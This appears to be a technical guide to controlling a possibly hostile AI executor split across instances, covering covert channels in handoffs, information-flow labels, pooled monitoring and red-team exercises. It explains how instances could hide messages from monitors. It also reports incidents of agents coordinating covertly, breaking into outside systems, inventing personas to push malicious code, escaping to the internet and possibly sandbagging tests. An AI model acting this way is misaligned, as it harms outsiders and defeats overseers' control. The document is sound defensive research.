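None of this stops an instance from putting a message in its own work. If the instance that chooses questions adds a note about the grading rule, the record will correctly identify the instance, its prompt and its inputs. The digest will match because the note was there when the recorder collected the file. Liu and Yu acknowledge that when an attacker controls what an agent writes, their system signs the result.

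The extra content may be as obvious as a sentence at the end of the file. It may also be encoded in choices that the subtask leaves open, such as which of several suitable questions the instance picks, and a reviewer may then find nothing wrong with the file. The operator can limit those choices, have a trusted component rewrite the file, or restrict who receives it.

### How much a handoff can carry

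Suppose instances may pass on only a form with five fields, each with eight options. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 ways to fill it in, so it can carry at most log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits. Each field can carry three bits, which is enough to name one of eight grading rules. A hostile instance could use one field to pass on the rule and fill in the other four honestly.

A free-text summary can carry much more. If each of 200 words could be any of 4,096 common words, the summary would carry 200 × 12 = 2,400 bits, though nearly all of those word sequences would be nonsense. More realistically, the writer might have two equally good wordings to choose from at 50 places in the text. The summary would then carry 50 bits, more than three times the form's limit, and still read normally. But the form is no safer than the summary for a three-bit secret, which would fit in either.

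How much information an instance can pass through the form depends on how many choices it can make freely. If the orchestrator can work out what a field should contain, it can reject any other entry, and the instance can't use that field for a message. If the orchestrator can check four of the five fields this way and limits the last to yes or no, the instance can pass only one bit through the form.

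Even one bit is useful to an executor. If the sender knows the rule and the receiver has no clues, one bit that the sender can set freely raises the best possible success rate from 12.5% to 25%. Two bits raise it to 50%, and three to 100%. Three forms with one such bit each can therefore carry the whole rule. These totals exclude anything the instance can signal through the time it takes or the number of forms it submits.

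The form protects longer secrets much better. A marker string of 20 random letters contains about 94 bits, so passing it on would take at least seven forms. This makes the ordinary marker test misleading here, because testers who planted such a string would never see it come through a single form and might conclude that the form was safe for the grading rule. They should instead plant one of eight values and compare the receiver's success rate with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

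### Rewriting by a trusted component

The orchestrator can also rebuild each artifact before another instance reads it. For a form or table, an ordinary program can copy the permitted entries into a new file and drop everything else, including comments and odd formatting. This doesn't remove a message in the entries themselves.

A trusted model needs to restate any free text. Restating removes most of the original wording but keeps the facts, so an instance could still signal through its choice of facts. The trusted model can remove more if it knows what the next subtask needs and leaves out the rest. Some useful detail will probably also be lost, and the company can measure this loss by comparing the finished work with and without rewriting.

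The rewriter shouldn't be another instance of the executor's model, since that instance might recognize a message and preserve it. The rewriter doesn't need to know the hidden plan, and if it did, its wording could reveal part of the plan.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything made from it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels to record who may see the data and which sources influenced it. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the scaffold can label a whole tool result or each field in it. The scaffold then checks the labels before every tool call and blocks calls that break the policy.

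When a file has several sources, the scaffold has to combine their labels. *SPA* (2026) gives each value a confidentiality label *c* and an integrity label *i*, which stands for how trustworthy the value is. It combines them like this:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

The result is at least as secret as each source and no more trustworthy than either. For a split job, *c* can be the set of revealing pieces used to make a file. A file made from the results table and the summary template then gets both labels.

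Labels are very useful because nobody has to find the hidden message. The scaffold puts the results table's label on every file from an instance that has seen the table, whether or not the file reveals anything. This broad rule is necessary because the scaffold has no way to determine which parts of a model's context affected its answer.

The same caution can stop a job. Suppose each instance has one revealing subtask, and the operator blocks any file whose labels would bring the receiving instance's total above two. The instance with the results table chooses the questions, so the list gets the table's label. The instance with the template then removes the duplicates, which adds a second label. The instance with the sheet of sample answers can't check the facts, because receiving the list would bring its total to three. The job stops at this second handoff even if the list contains nothing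 about the grading rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the general problem "label explosion", in which every file eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) studied how much useful work agents lose to these restrictions. The loss grew with the number of tool calls a task required. It also had rank correlations of up to 0.96 in absolute value (1 would be perfect) with certain features of the agent network. Densely connected systems lost less, but an operator could hardly use that finding here, since extra connections would give the executor more channels.

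A better remedy is to finish the question list before handing out any revealing subtask, as the company should do anyway, so that the list has no labels to spread. The orchestrator could also give each revealing subtask to an instance that does nothing else. Older information-flow systems similarly divided programs into smaller compartments. They also let a trusted step relax a label, as the orchestrator might do after reducing a file to entries it has checked.

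*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes softer labels that estimate how much each output reveals about its sources. Such labels might let a one-bit form through while blocking a long summary. But the estimates would have to be very precise to protect the grading rule, and testers already have trouble measuring how many bits real transcripts leak.

Most of this research also assumes a different adversary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, as did the earlier systems it builds on. It addresses threats from outside data, such as a web page with malicious instructions. When the model itself is hostile, it must not be able to influence the labels, so the scaffold has to assign them from its own record of what each instance received. The labels are only as reliable as those provenance records,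 and they can't track what the executor learned in training or received through an unknown channel.

To measure how much the labels hinder the job, the company should also run it with the labels switched off. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that its agent failed at some ordinary tasks even with no policy in force, mainly because the model refused them. Without the comparison, testers would wrongly blame the labels for failures like these.

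### A test in two parts

In the first part of the test, the red team tries to get the orchestrator to accept files whose records don't accurately describe their origins. It might change a file after the recorder has signed for it, reuse a valid record from an earlier job, submit work from the wrong subtask, or leave out the record. The orchestrator should reject all of these and still accept genuine files.

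The checks are ordinary programs, so submitting the same forgery 300 times reveals little more than submitting it once. Testers should try as many different forgeries as they can and rerun all of them whenever the scaffold changes. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to this part, because the forgeries are not a random sample of what an executor might try.

Testers also have to check the recorder. They give an instance a fixed list of actions to perform, let the red team try to alter the record, and then compare the record with the list. If the operator uses labels, the testers confirm that every file carries the label of every revealing piece its maker had seen.

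The second part covers extra content in files with true origins. The red team agrees on a strategy, then the testers give the sending instance one of eight values at random. The sender does its real subtask and hands over the result in the usual way. A fresh instance receives only the file that the orchestrator accepted, and names the value. After 300 jobs with each type of handoff, the results might look like these invented figures:

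| Handoff | Free capacity | Best possible rate | Names the value | Acceptable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text summary | At least 50 bits | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Summary rewritten by a trusted model | Unknown | Unknown | 41% | 93% |
| Five fields of eight options | 15 bits | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Four checked fields and one yes-or-no choice | 1 bit | 25% | 24% | 90% |

The five-field form lowers quality somewhat and protects the value hardly better than free text. Rewriting protects it much better, but nobody can calculate its limit, so a red team with a cleverer strategy might do considerably better than 41%. Only the last form has a known ceiling. If the red team clearly exceeded that ceiling, for example by naming the value in 40% of jobs, the testers would know that information was also getting through some other way.

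The company still has to decide whether it can accept one free bit. It can't if the receiving instance might already hold three revealing pieces. In that case, the orchestrator should fill in the last field itself or send the form to an instance that holds none of those pieces.

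## Testing monitoring across instances

Wiping, shuffling and checking can close only the channels the designers thought of. Monitoring may catch the executor using one they overlooked. A monitor is a program or model that reads records of the instances' work and alerts staff when something looks wrong. If it reads each instance's records separately, it can miss a joint effort in which no single instance does anything odd.

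### Why each piece can look harmless

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and contacting an outside address each look ordinary, and that only the sequence reveals a breach. It therefore advises companies to monitor an agent's whole chain of actions. When a job is split, that chain may run through several instances, so a complete record of one instance isn't enough.

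In the twelve-piece example, one instance might write the template for the final summary and save a spare copy in a shared folder. Another instance, which is choosing questions, might look through the folder before it starts, open the copy, and then pick somewhat more multiple-choice questions than usual. Read separately, the first transcript shows a tidy habit and the second a reasonable choice, so a reader would need both to see that a piece of the hidden plan had reached an instance that could use it.

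The 2026 attack is weaker evidence for pooled monitoring than it might seem. Many of OpenAI's agents stated what they had found in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent writing "We've found other agents!" A monitor reading that transcript alone could have flagged the attack, but OpenAI hadn't run its monitors on those tests. Pooling matters more when the executor doesn't disclose what it finds, or when an instance doesn't realize it is contributing to anything.

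### What a pooled view adds

A pooled monitor reads the records of many instances together and can look for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the monitor looks for | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected writes | An instance saves something on a shared service that its subtask didn't require | Backups and temporary files |
| Repeated strings | The same unusual text appears in two instances that had no common source for it | Copies of a model inventing the same name |
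| References to other runs | An instance addresses or describes another instance | Handover notes that the job requires |
| Linked actions | One instance writes something, another reads it, and the reader's work changes | Ordinary use of shared artifacts |

Unexpected writes are probably the easiest to detect, because the orchestrator has a list of what each subtask should produce. The monitor should flag any write that isn't on that list instead of looking for known kinds of message. OpenAI reports that its agents' notes in July took a different form from those in May, so a filter built around the earlier notes would probably have missed the later ones.

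A repeated string is strong evidence only if it is rare, and "yes" appears in almost every transcript. A search for repeated strings may therefore miss an instance that passes on a single yes-or-no answer about the grading rule. References to other runs are easy to spot if the agents talk openly, as OpenAI's agents did when they called themselves a "swarm".

The operator learns most from linked actions, since they suggest that an instance has used the information as well as received it. To link actions, the monitor needs reliable times and an identifying number for each instance, recorded where the instances can't reach them. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of the messages they studied, and they warn of small errors in the results. Patil and colleagues' defenders used the same approach on conversations, pooling their records of an attacker's questions.

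### Ten false alarms or fifty

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 instances a day, and a monitor that reads them one at a time raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. Staff then get 10 false alerts a day. A monitor that compares every instance with every other has to make

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

comparisons, or about 50 million. Even if only one comparison in a million produces a false match, staff get 50 false alerts a day. The error rate per comparison is a thousand times lower, but there are five times as many false alerts.

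If each alert takes half an hour to check, 50 false alerts in a day take 25 hours of work. If the monitor also flags one real case that day, only one alert in 51 is real, and staff who have just dismissed dozens of alerts may be slow to believe the next one.

Doubling the number of instances doubles the single-instance monitor's false alerts to 20, but roughly quadruples the pooled monitor's to 200. Checking every group of three among 10,000 instances would require about 167 billion comparisons and, at the same error rate, produce about 167,000 false matches.

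The operator can make fewer comparisons by grouping instances that are more likely to be in contact. Each job in the twelve-piece example has four instances, so 10,000 instances make up 2,500 jobs with six pairs each. The table compares this with other ways of grouping. It assumes one false match per million comparisons, that all the instances use one package store, and that 100 of them write something unexpected to it.

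| Instances compared | Comparisons a day | False matches a day | Contact it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 50 million | 50 | With instances from earlier days |
| Pairs in the same job | 15,000 | 0.015 | Between jobs |
| Pairs in the same series of 100 jobs with one grading rule | 2 million | 2 | Between series |
| Pairs among the 100 unexpected writers | 4,950 | 0.005 | With instances that only read |
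| Each unexpected writer with every user of the store | 1 million | 1 | Through any other service |

Grouping by job leaves about one false match every 67 days. The operator could then use a much more sensitive monitor, because one false match per thousand comparisons would produce only 15 alerts a day. But OpenAI's agents had many different tasks, so this grouping would have missed much of the contact between them.

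Grouping by service catches contact between jobs, but it doesn't help if every instance uses the same service. The methods in the last two rows solve this by starting from the unexpected writes. They still miss contact through an unmonitored service, such as a public wiki.

An instance can also read a message days after another instance left it. If the monitor also compared each day's instances with those of the previous six days, it would make about 650 million comparisons and produce 650 false matches a day. OpenAI's agents had posted on the German wiki for about three weeks, much longer than this seven-day window, before they began coordinating in large numbers.

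A monitor can count how many instances visit each unlisted file or address instead of comparing pairs. This would have worked well on the main message board in July, where 53 agents posted within three hours, but it would not catch two instances that exchange a single answer.

False alarms can also come in bursts, which an average rate doesn't show. If the package store fails, hundreds of instances may look for another source of packages within the same hour and all set off the monitor. The operator should group alerts that appear to have the same cause, but staff still need to read a few of the transcripts, because hostile instances could also set off many alerts at once.

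### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Before the attack, OpenAI monitored most use of its internal coding agents and many training runs. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools. For its more powerful Astra models, it monitors all work with tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitor that works in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators read the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*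 notes that OpenAI didn't say what share of its total computing that work represents.

Checking matches in stages reduces false alarms but can also miss real cases. If a second stage dismissed 90% of the 50 false matches in the example, staff would see five false matches a day. But if each stage missed 10% of the real cases it received, the two together would catch 81% of them.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that monitoring written reasoning offers little practical protection, because detecting something in one run is different from raising useful alerts across millions. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms per million runs, which supports his concern. He probably underestimates monitors with several stages, but judging one would require knowing both its false-alarm rate and how many real cases it catches.

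OpenAI is also developing rules for escalating unauthorized coordination between runs. Staff can apply these rules only after someone or something has connected the runs, and a pooled monitor is meant to do that.

Another addition is "deception-based tripwires". In security work, these are usually decoys, such as a false password that no legitimate task needs, so any use of one is suspicious. They suit a split job well because they don't require comparing instances. The company in the example could place a file that appears to contain the grading rule where no subtask would lead an instance to look. The file would give one of the seven wrong rules, chosen at random. If instances that never opened the file often prepared questions to suit the false rule, the company would have evidence that instances that had opened it were passing the rule on.

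OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitor flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the same two limits. Staff who receive these alerts can end the experiments involved. The company is also building tools to stop all tests of a given type at once and to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

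The two periods total an hour, which starts only when the monitor detects something. In the first three hours of the main board, agents posted about 400 messages an hour. A single answer can complete the grading rule, so a response after an hour would often come too late to keep the rule secret. But the company could still discard the questions and draw a new rule if it learned of the contact before using the test.

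### Would the new monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI says if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and worked for about three days between opening the message board and breaking in. But it is a retrospective claim from the company that built the monitor.

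When OpenAI reviewed its old records, it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at finding those behaviors. It doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the deployed version. If most of it is, the claim is weak evidence that the monitor would catch behaviors it hadn't been tuned to find. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, so the claim would be true even of a monitor that paged staff about every run.

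Nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies.

A warning "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could also have been fairly late. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, on the morning of 9 July. An alert the next morning could have come more than a day before the breach, but too late for Modal's customer.

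Paging staff is useful only if they act on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier warnings. The new rule about pausing should help, because staff no longer have to understand an alert fully before they stop a run. Rerunning a monitor on old transcripts can't show whether staff would have followed that rule in July.

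A more convincing test would freeze the monitor, then give it incidents its developers hadn't seen, mixed with many ordinary runs. An outside group would choose the incidents and count the detections and false alarms.

### How far to trust written reasoning

OpenAI's monitor relies partly on what models write while they work. According to Fortune, research by Anthropic and others has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

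OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. The company based this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also summarizes work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute didn't test whether the model actually does so and made no claim about how well monitors work on it overall.

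An operator who treats the executor as hostile should assume that it can leave incriminating facts out of its reasoning. The executor has less control over records of what each instance read and wrote, if a separate recorder collects them. However, according to the system card, subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake to a monitor that sees only actions. The monitor should read both the reasoning and the records, but the operator shouldn't treat a lack of incriminating reasoning as evidence that an instance is innocent.

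The reasoning may also be honest and still reveal nothing, because the instance may have no bad intention to write down. For example, it may save a spare copy of the template in case its machine crashes.

### Keeping the monitor closed

The operator uses a pooled monitor to check whether the executor has reassembled the hidden plan. The monitor receives all twelve subtasks, which puts the whole plan in one place, so it can work out the grading rule as easily as the pooled reader can. If an instance can read the monitor's files, the executor no longer needs to reassemble the plan itself.

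The records should flow only from the instances to the monitor. The monitor needs its own machines, storage and login, and it shouldn't use the instances' package store. The operator should keep the monitor's logs out of the executor's training data. Like the trusted rewriter, the monitor shouldn't run on the executor's model.

The monitor's responses can also leak the plan. If the monitor blocks files that mention the real grading rule but allows files that mention the other seven, an instance could identify the real rule by trying each one. To prevent this, the monitor should treat all eight rules alike, and instances should never see why it rejected a file.

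Even a pause gives the instances information they can act on. On the German wiki, agents began making backup copies when they noticed a moderator deleting pages. An operator who finds two instances in contact should usually stop the whole job, including instances that seem uninvolved, and preserve the evidence where none of them can reach it.

Testers can check the monitor's isolation by running the marker test on its files, alerts and settings. They can check its responses with the coin-toss comparison, switching the monitor on or off at random.

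### Scoring detection and decisions separately

To test the whole arrangement, the testers stage joint efforts based on the red team's best frozen attacks. Fresh instances carry them out on a copy of the system with no outside connections, while the monitor receives their records live, mixed with those of ordinary jobs. Some efforts should take place within one job and others across jobs, and their messages should range from a whole file to a single yes-or-no answer.

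The testers then record three results:

1. Detection is the share of staged efforts that the monitor flags, reported with the number of false alerts a day.
2. Time to detection runs from the first unauthorized contact to the alert. If the testers started the clock when the monitor first became suspicious, they would leave out the period when nobody knew.
3. Time to a decision runs from the alert until staff stop the job or dismiss the alert. The testers also record whether the decision was right.

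On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the test continue. That would count as a detection followed by a wrong decision, and a better detector alone would not have helped.

The staff on duty shouldn't know when a drill is coming, because people respond faster when they expect one. They should also receive ordinary false alarms, or someone who stopped every job would get a perfect score. A senior colleague who knows about the drill can keep them from shutting down unrelated work.

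The company might stage 100 efforts and have the staff respond to three versions of the monitor, using a different team for each. These figures are invented:

| Result | One instance at a time | Pooled | Pooled, without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts flagged | 34 | 81 | 58 |
| Median time to detection | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Median time to a decision | 25 minutes | 70 minutes | 75 minutes |
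| Rightly stopped | 30 | 60 | 41 |
| Stopped before the executor could use the rule | 20 | 33 | 19 |
| False alerts a day | 10 | 12 | 9 |

Pooling helps the monitor flag 47 more efforts, but staff stop only 13 more in time, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. Staff take longer to decide because they have to read several transcripts and work out how the transcripts fit together. The company would probably gain more by pausing suspicious jobs automatically while staff investigate than by improving the monitor again.

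The last column shows how much the monitor depends on text that a hostile executor could control. Without written reasoning, it flags 58 efforts instead of 81, and the company should use the lower figure when deciding how far to rely on monitoring. With 100 efforts, each percentage could be off by up to about 10 points, so repeating the test could easily change the smaller differences.

The median times cover only the efforts that the monitor flagged. When the monitor read one instance at a time, it never flagged 66 of the 100 efforts, so the median across all 100 would be "never". Leaving out missed efforts can make a monitor that catches only the most obvious cases look very fast.

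By the 3/*n* rule, about three million independent comparisons without a false match would support an upper limit of one in a million on the false-match rate. A single day with 10,000 instances provides 50 million comparisons, but they are far from independent. Each instance appears in 9,999 of them, so one strange transcript could cause thousands of false matches. The testers should instead count the false alerts that reach staff each day over several weeks of ordinary work.

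## Running the full exercise and reading the result

Separate tests of the four protections don't show how well they work together. The monitor may catch an attack that gets past the wipe, or one mistake may defeat both. To find out, testers have to run the whole job with every protection on and a red team trying to beat them all.

### The order of work

Three groups take part. The red team attacks, the defenders maintain the protections, and the testers hold the hidden plan and keep score. They work in this order:

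1. The testers write down the claim, the red team's affordances, the scoring, the number of trials and the safety rules, and the other groups sign them.
2. The testers measure how often someone names the plan by guessing, and how often a pooled reader names it.
3. They test each protection alone.
4. The red team attacks the system with all four protections, with none, and with each one switched off in turn.
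5. The defenders repair the weaknesses it found.
6. The red team attacks the repaired system, with enough time to look for new weaknesses.
7. The testers freeze the system and the best attack, then run as many trials as the claim requires.

Written rules matter most when someone dislikes the result. An operator whose split fails may object that the red team knew too much, and a red team that fails may ask for another week. Either can be a reasonable ground for a rerun, but the testers should report it as a new exercise.

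Guessing and pooled reading take little effort to measure, and measuring them first can save the company the rest of the work. If a single isolated instance names the rule more often than the claimed limit, the designers have to rewrite the subtasks before anyone attacks the system.

### What agents did in AISI's tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one of its tests had reached people outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

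In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

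AISI had given the agents the connection, so they didn't escape from a sandbox. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it had to go beyond the intended task to finish, but other agents went beyond the task even with the right instructions. No monitor was watching the runs live. The behavior began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff ended every run within an hour.

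One of the agents also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. In a test of a split job, contact like this would endanger outsiders and also spoil the measurements, because runs that share notes aren't independent trials.

### Safety rules for the exercise

In a follow-up that October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A red-team exercise needs such an environment even more, because it asks the players to misbehave.

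Every target should be a dummy. The company in the twelve-piece example can write grading rules for a test it will never run, and fill the system with invented accounts and passwords. It also has to check that the names it invents don't belong to anything real. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a test that the evaluation company Irregular ran for OpenAI, where a fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. Testers can avoid this by using domain endings reserved for testing.

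The exercise should also have no live internet access. In the Irregular test, the model's instructions said it had no access, but it did, so before each session testers should try to reach the internet from inside the system. If a subtask needs web pages, testers can supply stored copies. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now does this with an "offline world" of saved web material. Three US agencies recommended in October 2026 that operators use AI systems for red-teaming only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

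Someone outside both the red team and the defenders needs the authority to stop the exercise without proving that anything is wrong. The written rules should list events that always stop it, such as contact with an outside address, the appearance of real data, or a monitor going down.

The testers should check that the shutdown works before they start the exercise. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI found a route to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, even if the research task has no shutdown of its own.

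The rules also have to cover what happens to the findings. Testers should privately report any flaws in other companies' software to those companies, remove any accounts and files the players left, and keep the transcripts away from the executor and its training data. The defenders need the attack to check their repairs, so testers can't delete it immediately, but they can seal it and set a date for destroying it. They should keep the record of each run's settings longer, in case someone discovers a fault in the exercise months later.

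### Six configurations of 60 jobs

To find out what each protection contributes, the testers run the job with no protections, with all four, and with each one removed in turn. These six configurations, at 60 jobs each, take 360 jobs. Testing every combination would take 16 configurations and 960 jobs.

The red team needs a separate plan for each configuration and equal time to practice each one. If it wrote only one plan, for the full system, that plan would avoid the services that the wipe clears. Switching off the wipe would then change nothing, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the wipe was useless. The team can always reuse its full-system plan against a weaker system, so if removing a protection makes the team clearly less successful, its plan for that configuration was probably poor.

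The testers should run the configurations in a mixed order, so that a server problem one afternoon doesn't affect only one configuration. For each job, the orchestrator draws a new grading rule, and the testers randomly pick which of the four instances gives the only answer. If staff stop a job before that instance answers, the job counts as a failure for the red team.

The randomized split gives each instance one revealing subtask. Without any contact, the chosen instance can name the rule at most 19% of the time, or in about 11 jobs out of 60. A perfectly isolated system should therefore score about 11, not zero. The results might look like these invented figures:

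| Configuration | Rule named in 60 jobs | Rate | Change from all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protections | 55 | 92% | +52 points |
| All four | 24 | 40% | none |
| All but the wipe | 26 | 43% | +3 points |
| All but the randomized split | 29 | 48% | +8 points |
| All but the file checks | 41 | 68% | +28 points |
| All but the pooled monitor | 25 | 42% | +2 points |

The last column shows how much each protection adds to the other three. Only the file checks clearly add something. With 60 jobs each, two configurations with the same true rate can differ by about 17 points by chance. The randomized split may make an eight-point difference or none, and finding out would take about 550 jobs in each of the two configurations.

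The four single changes add up to about 41 points, but the protections together lower the rate by 52 points. A gap like this can be due to chance or to some protections having overlapping effects.

### Two protections with one weakness

Removing either the wipe or the monitor barely changes the result. Either both are useless, or each stops attacks that the other would have stopped. The testers can find out which by running a seventh configuration with both switched off. If the red team still named the rule in about 40% of jobs, neither would be helping much. If it named the rule in 52 of 60 jobs (87%), the company would need at least one of them, but having both would be hardly better than having one.

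The two protections together did no better than one, even though each can catch what the other misses. To find out why, the testers examined the 24 jobs, out of 60, in which the red team named the rule despite the full system. In busy periods, the scaffold switches to a backup package store. It did so in 15 jobs, and the red team named the rule in 14 of them. In the other 45 jobs, the red team named it 10 times (22%), about as often as an isolated instance could.

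The wipe and the monitor both get their list of services from the same file, and the backup store isn't in it, so the wipe doesn't clear that store and the monitor doesn't watch it. The separate tests missed the problem because the testers used the same list to decide where to plant their marker strings.

The chance that protections A and B both fail is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

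where the last term is the chance that B fails in jobs where A has failed. In this example, each fails in one job in four. If the causes were unrelated, both would fail in only one job in 16, and the red team would name the rule in about 16 of 60 jobs. Because they share a cause, B fails whenever A does, so both fail in one job in four and the red team succeeds 24 times.

A shared cause can also link tests at different companies. According to SC Media, Irregular said the incidents its customers had disclosed came from the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Before Irregular found the fault, two companies with clean results from that scenario could have mistaken each other's results for independent confirmation.

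Designers can look for shared causes of failure before the red team starts. For each protection, they list everything it relies on, including data, logins, machines, signing keys and the people on duty. Anything on two lists could defeat both protections at once. For example, the file checks and the monitor may both depend on the recorder. The testers can then break each shared part and count how many protections stop working.

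### Repairing the system and attacking it again

The defenders can restore both protections by adding the backup store to the list. It would be better if the monitor also got its list from the network's record of every machine that instances contact, because another omission from the shared file would then defeat only the wipe.

Replaying an old attack is a quick way to check a fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it took unwanted actions. OpenAI then replayed a small set of these cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

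OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. But a recording can't adapt, and agents that found their usual route closed would have looked for another, as they did when OpenAI rebuilt its package store in July. The red team therefore needs time to plan a new attack, and it should know about the repair if the deployed model could discover it.

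OpenAI ran a larger cycle of this kind after the escape on 20 September. It paused frontier training and used teams of agents, running on its most capable cyber models, to look for weaknesses in its research systems. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that the agents worked on isolated copies and were given code and configuration details. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication across isolated tasks among the agents' findings.

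According to Engadget, some of this communication went through hardware the agents shared. Clearing files, shuffling subtasks and checking provenance would not have blocked it. OpenAI added checks for attempted collaboration to its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October.

In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents had found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There may still be routes that are difficult to use, or that an agent couldn't use without revealing its activity, so the containment still depends partly on monitoring. Diario TI adds that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

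In the invented example, the red team's new attack names the rule in 12 of 60 jobs, close to the 11 expected from an isolated instance. This is encouraging, but 60 jobs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The testers freeze the repaired system and the attack, then run 300 more jobs. The red team names the rule in 60 of them (20%), so the true rate is probably below 24%.

### Why a red team may fail

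A success proves reassembly is possible, but a failure is harder to interpret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, but failing at it doesn't establish an upper bound. When a red team does no better than an isolated instance, the cause may be a weak team, too few affordances, a model that didn't try, or a split that prevents reassembly.

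Testers can plant a leak to check whether a team is too weak to find one. They could restore the unlisted backup store on a copy of the system, then give the copy to teams that haven't heard of the store. If only one of three teams finds it, the failure against the real system is poor evidence. Even if all three find it, the true success rate of such teams could be as low as 37%.

An outside team may find weaknesses that the company's own staff overlook, if it gets enough access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give four outside evaluators access to model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, among other things. A company that gave outsiders much less access would learn little if they found no weaknesses.

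To check whether the original test gave the team too few affordances, the testers repeat the attack at the high level. If the team now succeeds, the testers remove the extra affordances one at a time until it fails again. Suppose it fails when they remove a private notebook that lasts between jobs. If the wipe has passed its own test, the executor has no such notebook, so the original result stands.

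Whenever instances of the executor's model carry out the frozen plan, they may recognize the test and hold back, so the result may reflect a lack of effort. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the AISI incident led to a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

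The testers can give the same split plan to human players, and have both the players and the model try a harmless puzzle with the same structure. If the players succeed on the real plan but the model solves only the puzzle, the model probably held back. If both solve the puzzle but fail on the real plan, the split is more likely to be the reason.

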